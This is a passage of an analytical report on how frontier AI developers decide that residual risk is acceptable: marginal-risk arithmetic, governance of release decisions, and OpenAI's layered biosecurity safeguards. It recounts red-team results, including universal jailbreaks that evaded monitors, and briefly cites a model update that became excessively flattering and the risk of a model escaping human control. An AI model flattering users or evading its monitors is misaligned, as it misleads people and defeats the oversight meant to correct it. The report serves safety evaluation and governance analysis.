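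Suppose, again with invented figures, that five developers all believe AI models together should cause at most one biological attack every 200 years. The models already on the market cause one every 250 years, or 0.004 a year. Each developer then releases two new models. Each release adds one attack every 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year, which every developer considers small enough to accept.

The first release brings the total exactly to the limit. After all ten, the expected rate is 0.014 a year, nearly three times what any of the five developers would have accepted for the whole industry, even though none of them has broken its own rule.

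The result is worse if each developer judges its addition as a proportion of the existing risk. Suppose each release may add up to a quarter of the current total risk, and every developer uses the full allowance. The first release adds 0.001, as before, but each release increases the allowance for the next. The tenth adds about 0.0075, which is more than the developers originally thought acceptable for all models together.

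| Releases so far | Years per attack, if each release adds 0.001 a year | Years per attack, if each release adds a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 111 | 82 |
| 10 | 71 | 27 |

Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline would reveal it, because the developer of the tenth release would have to compare the new total with the original 0.004. Anthropic's promise to report the absolute risk of its own models also helps, but someone still has to add up the risks across companies. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

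### Does restraint by one developer help?

The argument for counting competitors' risk is strongest when a safeguard causes real problems for legitimate users and prevents almost no harm. The classifier in section 1 refused 100,000 harmless questions a year. If every attacker had already moved to another model, students and doctors would have their questions refused for no gain in safety. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back safeguards seems reasonable in such a case.

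These conditions are hard to meet, however. Attackers have to know that the weaker model exists and be able to switch to it easily. They must also gain nothing from using two models together, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because different models have different strengths. An open-weight model that anyone can download and test comes closest to meeting these conditions, although running it can take skill and expensive hardware. It also raises the baseline permanently, because nobody can recall the copies.

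The argument is much weaker for harm that doesn't depend on an attacker choosing between models. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other chatbots do. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with the same chance roughly doubles the risk. Consistent with this, Google DeepMind doesn't consider other public models when it judges deployment safeguards for research and misalignment risks.

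A developer also has to know what its rival has done, which is difficult because companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Outsiders can measure how often a rival's model refuses and how much effort a jailbreak takes, but they can't easily tell whether the rival's monitors would catch the attacker afterward. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to assume that they wouldn't. Joint testing would help, and developers have already collaborated on some evaluations, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its framework how it would verify a rival's safeguards.

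Anthropic's case for continuing to develop AI when others are careless is broader than the case for dropping a useless classifier. It includes the claim that a responsible company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes how the company made this case in August. It listed the benefits of its work, including the delayed release of its Mythos Preview model, its support for state safety laws and its publication of its own failures, and concluded that continuing passed a cost-benefit test.

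But Anthropic also acknowledged in that report that it speeds up its competitors. They use Claude in their own research, and they distill it without permission, meaning that they train models on its outputs. A distilled model may keep the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A developer's release can therefore help create the rival with weak safeguards that it later cites as a reason to go ahead. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the claimed benefits but says the company obviously can't be objective about them.

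Much of the disagreement is about whether competitors would respond to restraint. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If rivals will behave the same way regardless, one company's restraint may do little except reduce its own influence. But if they respond to each other, the first company to weaken its safeguards gives the rest a reason to follow, and the least responsible developer ends up setting the standard. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors should encourage care, but only if companies can prove to each other that they are careful.

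Someone may still be responsible for a harm that would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could truthfully say that precautions at its own mine would not have saved the worker. Courts in some countries would still hold all five liable.

### Has any developer used the argument?

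As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have used section 4.3, and it would have to announce any use. When it released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September, it listed the seven most important points about the launch's safety. None mentioned competitors' models, and OpenAI relied on its own strengthened protections. It had also temporarily slowed its training that summer without making this conditional on rivals doing the same. The clause may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

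A comparison with rivals would be harder to spot at Google DeepMind, where it is one of several factors in an ordinary decision. It could change the outcome without the company formally lowering any safeguard.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discussed both absolute and marginal risk in its August report, but the company had little need to rely on marginal risk. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment only from "very low" to "low". The requirement for approval by the board and the Trust is meant for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk when the industry's absolute risk is high.

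Competitors have had a clearer effect on Anthropic's rules than on any particular release, since they were a main reason for the change in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, a member of Anthropic's staff argued that the policy had always allowed for such a change. Earlier versions had warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, though the author conceded that readers could easily have got the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Five months later, Anthropic wrote that it had changed the policy to prepare for a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others press ahead without strong safeguards, and that this situation "has not yet arisen".

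## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the decision or chooses someone else to make it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a second officer decide together. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal body whose members it does not name. Other people advise these decision-makers and in some cases can reverse their decisions. But for an ordinary release, none of the three companies commits to getting agreement beforehand from anyone outside its management.

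### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It first receives a Capabilities Report with the results of the tests for dangerous abilities. It can then conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study by an outside evaluator. SAG also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

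For a model that has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's SAG also reviews the Safeguards Report. SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions.

None of these is a plain recommendation against release. If SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, it might propose giving the model only to vetted biologists. Or it might propose adding a safeguard that nobody has built yet, which would in effect be advice to wait. OpenAI also says SAG will try to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

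Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including "accepting any residual risks", and can reject SAG's advice. A model at the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and SAG is responsible for assessing whether they are sufficient. OpenAI does not settle in its framework whether the chief executive would breach it by releasing a model whose safeguards SAG found insufficient. A critic would call this a breach, but the chief executive could answer that leadership has the final say and disagreed with SAG about the evidence.

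Leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, so a chief executive who found a member too cautious could choose someone else when the term ends. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so SAG could send a recommendation that most of its members disagree with.

SAG also can't delay a release by repeatedly asking for more evaluation, which would in effect give it a veto. OpenAI allows leadership to decide without SAG's participation and says that SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster". This power isn't limited to emergencies, and there is a separate fast-track procedure for urgent risks.

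OpenAI's board is above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI does not promise in the framework that the committee will see a decision before release. Reversing a decision after release could take the model offline but couldn't undo any help an attacker had already got from it.

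The committee has gained authority since OpenAI wrote those rules in April 2025. When the company restructured that October, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on its legal duties, the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. For releases in the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee the most serious risks.

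All of these people depend on the staff who test the models and write the reports. One such group, OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, was the subject of a public dispute in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that the Financial Times had reported the team's disbanding in July, and that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Three months later the company brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names these organizations and describes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Outside assessors can make the evidence more trustworthy, but OpenAI's leadership still decides what to do with it.

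### Google DeepMind

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind deploys a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" determines that the residual risk is acceptable. The same function reviews important changes to a safety case after release. It can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the full capability assessment, provided it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

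Google DeepMind does not say who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the section on governance, it says that it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. This does not make clear whether one executive or a committee makes the final decision.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) is more specific. Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum "which approves model releases", while other reviewers examine the applications that Google builds on those models. The forum is probably the governance function in the framework, though Google doesn't say so. Google also doesn't say who sits on the forum, how it reaches a decision, or whether a member with safety concerns could block a release.

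Google also has an Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities, but the report describes no role for it in approving particular models.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The two officers receive this feedback with the report, which makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody raised a problem. They then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with any plans that depend on it.

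Anthropic also releases models between Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer has a role in these releases too, because the officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and deciding how to interpret the policy. But Anthropic does not explain in the policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints the officer and who can dismiss them. As a member of staff, the officer may find it hard to refuse a chief executive who is determined to go ahead.

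The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, when the officers send them the report and the internal feedback. Both must approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This gives them a veto, but only if someone judges the role to be "major", and the officers are the first who can make that judgment.

In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. In the ordinary process, therefore, the officers will already have decided by the time the review arrives. Anthropic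 says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

The trustees are the most clearly independent people in any of these arrangements. In its July announcement of the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity. The Trust's main power is still its role in choosing the board, which is a slow way to influence an imminent release. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, wrote that critics still question the structure.

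The executives cannot change the policy by themselves. They propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Four other developers published less detailed frameworks in 2025. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision after receiving a recommendation that argued the benefits outweighed the residual risk. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more information or require more safeguards. If evaluators found that an Amazon model exceeded a critical threshold, they reported this to the head of the development team, the chief security officer and lawyers. Senior leaders then had to approve the model's safeguards. xAI assigned "risk owners" to deal with particular risks, but did not say who would give final approval for a release.

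All four kept the decision inside the company. Amazon did at least bring the result to a security chief and to lawyers, who have different responsibilities from the executive whose team built the model.

### How the three largest developers compare

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Unnamed "governance function", probably the Launch Review forum | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
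| Independence from commercial goals | Leadership appoints the advisers; the board committee belongs to the nonprofit | Not described | Both officers work for the company; trustees hold no equity |
| Power to veto | None for SAG; the board can reverse, and its committee can halt a release | The forum approves releases, but its voting rules are not public | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
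| Rules for delegation | Chief executive can designate someone, with no stated limits | Not described | None stated for the two officers |
| Record of the decision | SAG's reasoning and a written justification | Public model reports, with no promise to record who decided | Risk Report, with the decision and feedback sent to the board and Trust |

Anthropic comes closest to identifying who accepted a risk, since its policy assigns the decision to two offices, each held by one person. OpenAI comes close too, but its chief executive can designate someone else to decide, and the company doesn't limit who that can be. The designee could be the head of the product that needs the model. If something went wrong, the public might not know whether the chief executive had looked at the evidence. OpenAI could easily fix this by using the system card, the document it publishes with a new model, to name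 the person who made each decision.

OpenAI promises to document SAG's decision and reasoning. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI adds that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. Employees can request a summary of SAG's recommendation, so they could compare the advice with what the company did. The public can't easily make that comparison, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but doesn't specifically promise to disclose when leadership has rejected SAG's advice.

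Anthropic gives the unredacted final report to at least 200 employees and discloses where it has removed material from the public version. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewers do not judge whether the officers accepted too much risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes sorting models into risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, called this a violation. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and it had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, readers could not learn from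 the system cards which level of loss-of-control risk it had accepted.

OpenAI may extend the record to decisions made during training. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for this.

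### Should the people who gain from a release accept its risks?

The executives who approve a model are also responsible for the company's revenue, and many own shares. The people who would die in a biological attack have no part in the decision. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and, according to its *Announcements*, began presenting its planned share offering to investors the next day. There is no evidence that the offering affected the safety decision. But a delay that week would presumably have been expensive, and the same executives would have had to weigh that expense against the risk.

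The company's interests can differ from the public's, as the invented example from section 1 shows. The released model there leads to one attack every 38 years. Suppose a stronger classifier would halve that rate but take two months to build, costing the company $300 million in lost profit. Suppose also that an attack would kill 5,000 people and cost the company $5 billion in damages and lost business. If the model stays in use for a year, the better classifier prevents 0.013 attacks on average. That saves the company about $66 million, much less than it loses from the delay. It also saves about 66 lives on average, worth about $660 million if each is valued at $10 million, which is roughly the figure US regulators use. Users would lose two months of access, which might also be worth a great deal. An executive who counted only the company's gains and losses would release the model without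 weighing the lives saved against the users' loss.

Developers make much of this judgement before anyone signs off on the risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that they also decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She argues that nobody holds developers accountable for these choices or makes them disclose the choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders criticise a decision, but the company would still make it.

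The main argument for leaving the decision with a chief executive is that accountability requires one final decision-maker. A board that is unhappy with the result then knows whom to dismiss. If ten committee members approve a release, each can later blame the other nine. If SAG could stop any release, a chief executive could treat the lack of an objection as permission and blame SAG for a bad outcome. A chief executive can also weigh things that safety reviewers may not see, such as whether a delay would leave hospitals without a tool for finding flaws in their systems.

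I find one part of this convincing: somebody should have to own the decision to go ahead.

A company can have one final decision-maker and still let someone else block a deployment. It could require both the chief executive's signature and the agreement of a safety officer whom the board appoints and only the board can dismiss. The officer might block too much, because people would blame them for a disaster but rarely for a cure that arrived late. The board could deal with this by keeping the power to override the officer, provided it did so in writing. There would still be one final decision-maker, and anyone reading the record could see when the company had gone ahead over an objection.

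### Has anyone overruled the advice or held back a release?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-sourced case of OpenAI's leadership overruling SAG on a risk of severe harm. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because OpenAI doesn't routinely publish SAG's recommendations.

The closest documented case involved a less serious harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its measurements and trials with users looked good. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and later called the launch "the wrong call". A developer could easily face the same decision with a more dangerous model, with good test results in favour of release and only testers' impressions against it.

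Developers have sometimes held models back, as when OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or obliged, to hold it back if they see signs of trouble. Under Anthropic's policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer mostly decide whether to hold a model back, since neither the board nor the Trust normally has to approve a decision to go ahead.

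## How did OpenAI judge its safeguards against biological misuse?

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks on its own. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, so it needed safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found that its safeguards met this standard. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) publicly summarizes the case for the safeguards, leaving out details that might help attackers.

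OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave the agent ten questions that depended on finding obscure publications. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused. They rated its biological knowledge close to a specialist's, but also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to cross it.

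The High label was therefore a precaution. SAG was judging safeguards against a danger that might not have existed yet, and nobody had a good estimate of the inherent risk.

### Layers of protection

OpenAI worked with outside experts to map how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and to identify the steps an attacker could not skip. It concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Much of the case for the safeguards depends on this conclusion, because if one dangerous answer isn't enough to build a weapon, the company can miss some dangerous answers and still have time to notice the attacker.

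"Dual-use" requests, which could serve either medicine or weapons, are the hardest to police. OpenAI trained the model to refuse any help with weapons and to give only general answers on risky dual-use topics. Two automated systems then checked all of the agent's traffic, and OpenAI used a further process to find accounts to ban.

| Layer | What it does | How OpenAI tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
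| Refusal training | The model refuses or keeps its answer general | Prompts from red teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | 87.9% of answers safe |
| Refusal training | As above | Hard prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of answers safe |
| Topic classifier | Finds conversations about biology and sends them to the monitor | A sample resembling normal traffic | Caught 96.0% |
| Reasoning monitor | Judges how dangerous the content is and blocks it if necessary | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that fooled an earlier version | Caught 83.8% |
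| Account enforcement | Software and staff review suspicious accounts and ban users | Two days of red-team traffic | Staff banned every active red teamer |

OpenAI chose to favour recall, the share of dangerous content that a classifier catches, and accept more false alarms. In the monitor's test, about a third of the content it flagged was not dangerous enough to block.

OpenAI did not publish a combined figure for all the layers, but a rough calculation shows why one would matter. If the two classifiers fail independently, about 20% of dangerous answers get past them. If the model gives an unsafe answer to 12% of expert attacks, about 2.4% of those attacks succeed. That is close to the 3% in section 1's invented example, and someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once.

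This is not an estimate of the real leak rate, because the tests used different sets of prompts, most of them deliberately hard. The failures also probably aren't independent, since a jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor.

The enforcement result is harder to interpret because red teamers send an unusual number of dangerous requests, which makes them easy to find. Someone who asked one careful question a day from several accounts would be much harder to spot. OpenAI said it had measures to stop banned users from returning under new accounts, but it did not publish a test of them.

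### What the testers found

OpenAI asked 16 experienced red teamers, all with relevant PhDs, to attack a pre-release version of the agent. They tried to score as highly as possible on rubrics that represented steps towards a weapon. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of these, the company either patched the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not disclose the thresholds, or how many of the 16 submissions it had reclassified as allowed.

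FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities that each defeated some but not all layers of safeguards. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. But it found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

The UK AI Security Institute had the most success attacking the safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. The institute had help that ordinary attackers lack, including OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing. OpenAI therefore released the agent with good evidence that the known attacks no longer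 worked, but little evidence about how long a skilled team would need to find another.

OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help through the safeguards. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. They used search engines for one quiz and had ChatGPT agent for the other. On abrin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

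This study could rule out only a large benefit. OpenAI designed it to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and the results were evidence against an effect that large. The abrin scores imply an effect of roughly 0.26 standard deviations, but the true effect could plausibly have been zero or more than twice as large. A one-hour quiz is also weak evidence of what someone could learn over weeks or months, which OpenAI had identified as the most important threat.

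### Why OpenAI found the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI accepted that somebody might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but concluded, "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized". It gave three main reasons: such a jailbreak would be challenging to find, users who looked for dangerous content might get banned, and the company expected to find and fix any jailbreak that became public. To help with the third, it offered rewards to selected researchers who reported universal jailbreaks.

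These reasons support each other if an attacker needs months of help, because the attacker would have to find a jailbreak, keep it working and avoid a ban for the whole period. But the third reason doesn't apply to an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, so protection against that attacker depends on how hard jailbreaks are to find and on account enforcement. The institute's seven attacks show that a skilled, well-informed team could find one, and enforcement had the least published evidence of any layer.

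OpenAI listed four other remaining risks, and gave a reason for accepting each:

- Experts disagree about which dual-use information is dangerous, so the policy may let some of it through. OpenAI thought its policy was cautious enough that it would more often block harmless questions.
- Users might collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions. OpenAI considered this risk low because of the novice study.
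- Dangerous text might briefly appear in the agent's visible working before the system blocked the final answer. OpenAI doubted that it would be detailed enough to do much harm.
- Vetted scientists would later get a less restricted version, and one of them might misuse it or fail to protect it. OpenAI relied on its vetting and access conditions.

The second reason overstates the evidence. OpenAI wrote that novices had been "unable to gain significant uplift", but its study was designed to detect only a large benefit, and an hour-long quiz cannot test what someone might assemble over many sessions.

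OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI did not publish a numerical limit, an estimate of the chance of an attack or any dissenting view. Readers can't tell whether the group was unanimous or what result would have made it reject the safeguards.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a mostly favourable assessment. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence of danger and for publishing so much about its tests. She also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how the company would vet scientists for special access, and how quickly it could detect and stop an attacker. OpenAI's later system cards contain a good deal about resistance to jailbreaks, but they describe vetting only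 in general terms and don't report how long it typically takes to ban an attacker.

### GPT-5 and a jailbreak still being patched

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, on 7 August 2025, and again treated its main reasoning model as High in biology as a precaution. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the same monitoring models protected GPT-5, so the company reprinted their recall figures from July instead of testing them again. This was reasonable for the topic classifier, which only had to recognise biology, but less so for the reasoning monitor, because GPT-5 might write dangerous answers differently from the earlier model.

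Most of the other testing was new. GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers to 92.1% of the expert red teamers' prompts, up from 82.9% for o3. GPT-5 was the first model with High capability in biology that outside developers could build into their own products, which made it harder for OpenAI to know who was asking a question. OpenAI let developers label their individual users so that it could block one person without cutting off a whole product.

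Nineteen biologists then tried for ten days to jailbreak this developer version. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or one every eight hours. Most contained some prohibited content, but only three contained anything that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three.

Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems, ran a much larger test. Its participants made 28,367 attempts to jailbreak the model, and 277 (about 1%) succeeded. OpenAI grouped these jailbreaks into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that the other two weren't really harmful. The system also blocked participants about once every four messages, which should make a months-long project difficult to hide.

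FAR.AI found a possible way around the whole monitoring system in 80 hours, although it badly degraded the model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of the safeguards. On release day, OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched" and argued that developing it would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group therefore found the safeguards sufficient even though at least one complete bypass remained unfixed.

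This decision may have been defensible, because OpenAI's framework allows it to rely on catching users if the model's refusals fail, and the institute had access to information that the public did not. But OpenAI did not mention the bypass in the part of the card that explains which remaining risks it accepted, although it had written that this part would outline any vulnerabilities it had not addressed. The part repeats most of the July argument, including the claim about novices from the ChatGPT agent study, and adds a general paragraph about developers and their users.

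### When there are no safeguards to rely on

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could download them, retrain them to stop refusing, and run them where OpenAI could not monitor use or ban accounts. OpenAI therefore had to base its release decision on the models' capability. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and SAG concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold.

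If that conclusion proved wrong, OpenAI could not withdraw the models or strengthen their monitors, as it could with ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI made another decision about capability in March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4 mini and judged it to be below the High threshold. It still gave the model full safety training. OpenAI explained in an appendix to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that GPT-5 had probably not been High in biology either, and that GPT-5.4 mini was about as capable as GPT-5. The mini model scored below GPT-5 on three of OpenAI's four automated tests, but above it on three if every refusal counted as a correct answer, a convention OpenAI called very conservative. OpenAI gave more weight to a laboratory trial than to these tests.

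### How much do the models help in a real laboratory?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and had them carry out virology-related tasks in a physical laboratory. Both groups had the internet, and one also had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without safety classifiers, with GPT-5 added partway through. OpenAI reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. These tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

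OpenAI called this "compelling evidence" that GPT-5 had not reached the High threshold. The trial is better evidence than a written quiz because it tested whether people could do the work. It also found a gap between how well models score on biology tests and how much they help in a laboratory. These results suggest that the risk SAG accepted in the summer of 2025 was probably smaller than OpenAI had feared.

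The result is less conclusive than OpenAI's wording suggests. With 153 participants, the two percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so one or two more successes would have reversed the order. The study's broader estimate was that AI multiplied novices' success by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing novices' success and with AI more than doubling it. Many people would call a doubling "meaningful" help, the word OpenAI's threshold uses.

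OpenAI acknowledged that participants may have had weaker incentives than a real attacker, and that some didn't use features such as image analysis. It accepted that novices might do better under more favourable conditions, but said this was not the relevant standard. That position is hard to reconcile with its usual practice of treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A determined attacker would have strong reason to learn to use the model well.

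OpenAI continued to treat its later models as High. The main part of the same card covers GPT-5.4 Thinking's biology safeguards in a single sentence, which refers readers to the GPT-5 card. The monitor figures in the GPT-5 card came from ChatGPT agent, so by March 2026 the newest public measurement of the monitor's recall behind this reference was eight months old. OpenAI may well have improved the monitor since then, but that sentence offers no new evidence of it.

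### From GPT-5.6 to Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a new safeguard for Sol and Terra, the two stronger of the three GPT-5.6 models. "Activation classifiers" monitor the calculations inside a model as it writes and can interrupt an answer before the user sees all of it. This gives OpenAI warning signs beyond the wording of a request or an answer.

OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an AI chip. Outside groups continued to test the models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the group examined Sol's capabilities with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. When OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna in August, it treated them as High and applied the safeguards from the July card.

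GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, rated Critical for cybersecurity but still High for biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four new or retained tests of whether the model could help experts design novel biological threats, such as predicting which coronaviruses could enter the cells of different mammals. Astra fell short of the provisional Critical threshold on all four. OpenAI acknowledged that most of these thresholds were difficult to set, and based them partly on internal discussion and advice from outside experts.

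Astra refused dangerous biology requests much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of adversarial prompts about severe biological risks, the model on its own refused 98.2%, compared with 10.3% for Sol. This exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI chose attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks. In another evaluation, OpenAI reported that Astra answered 99.8% of severe biology prompts safely, up from 94.3% for Sol.

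SecureBio's results were less favorable. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It gave a substantive answer to about one in six. SecureBio and OpenAI may have different standards for what should be refused, and some of the answers may have been fairly harmless. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the 99.8% as a measure of the whole system's protection.

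The improvement came with almost five times as many wrong refusals. Astra answered 95.3% of SecureBio's harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model give more prohibited help without greatly reducing its ability. OpenAI did not report separate biology results from these organisations. The card's safeguards chapter also does not describe any government testing of Astra's biological safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute had found the most serious weaknesses in the two systems from 2025.

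Nineteen days later, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High in biology and gave them the safeguards from GPT-5.6. Sol refused 81.3% of the severe biology prompts and Luna refused 73.0%, both well below Astra's rate, so the monitors have to catch more for these models than for Astra. OpenAI accepted them by referring to the earlier safeguards and did not publish a new argument that those safeguards were enough.

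### More evidence, less explanation

OpenAI ended the safeguards chapters of the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 system cards by listing the remaining risks and explaining why it accepted each one. It did not include such a list for Astra. It wrote that its internal report had informed SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards "are sufficient for Astra's public launch". OpenAI was clearer here than in the earlier cards about who decided, because it mentioned leadership as well as SAG, but it explained less about why.

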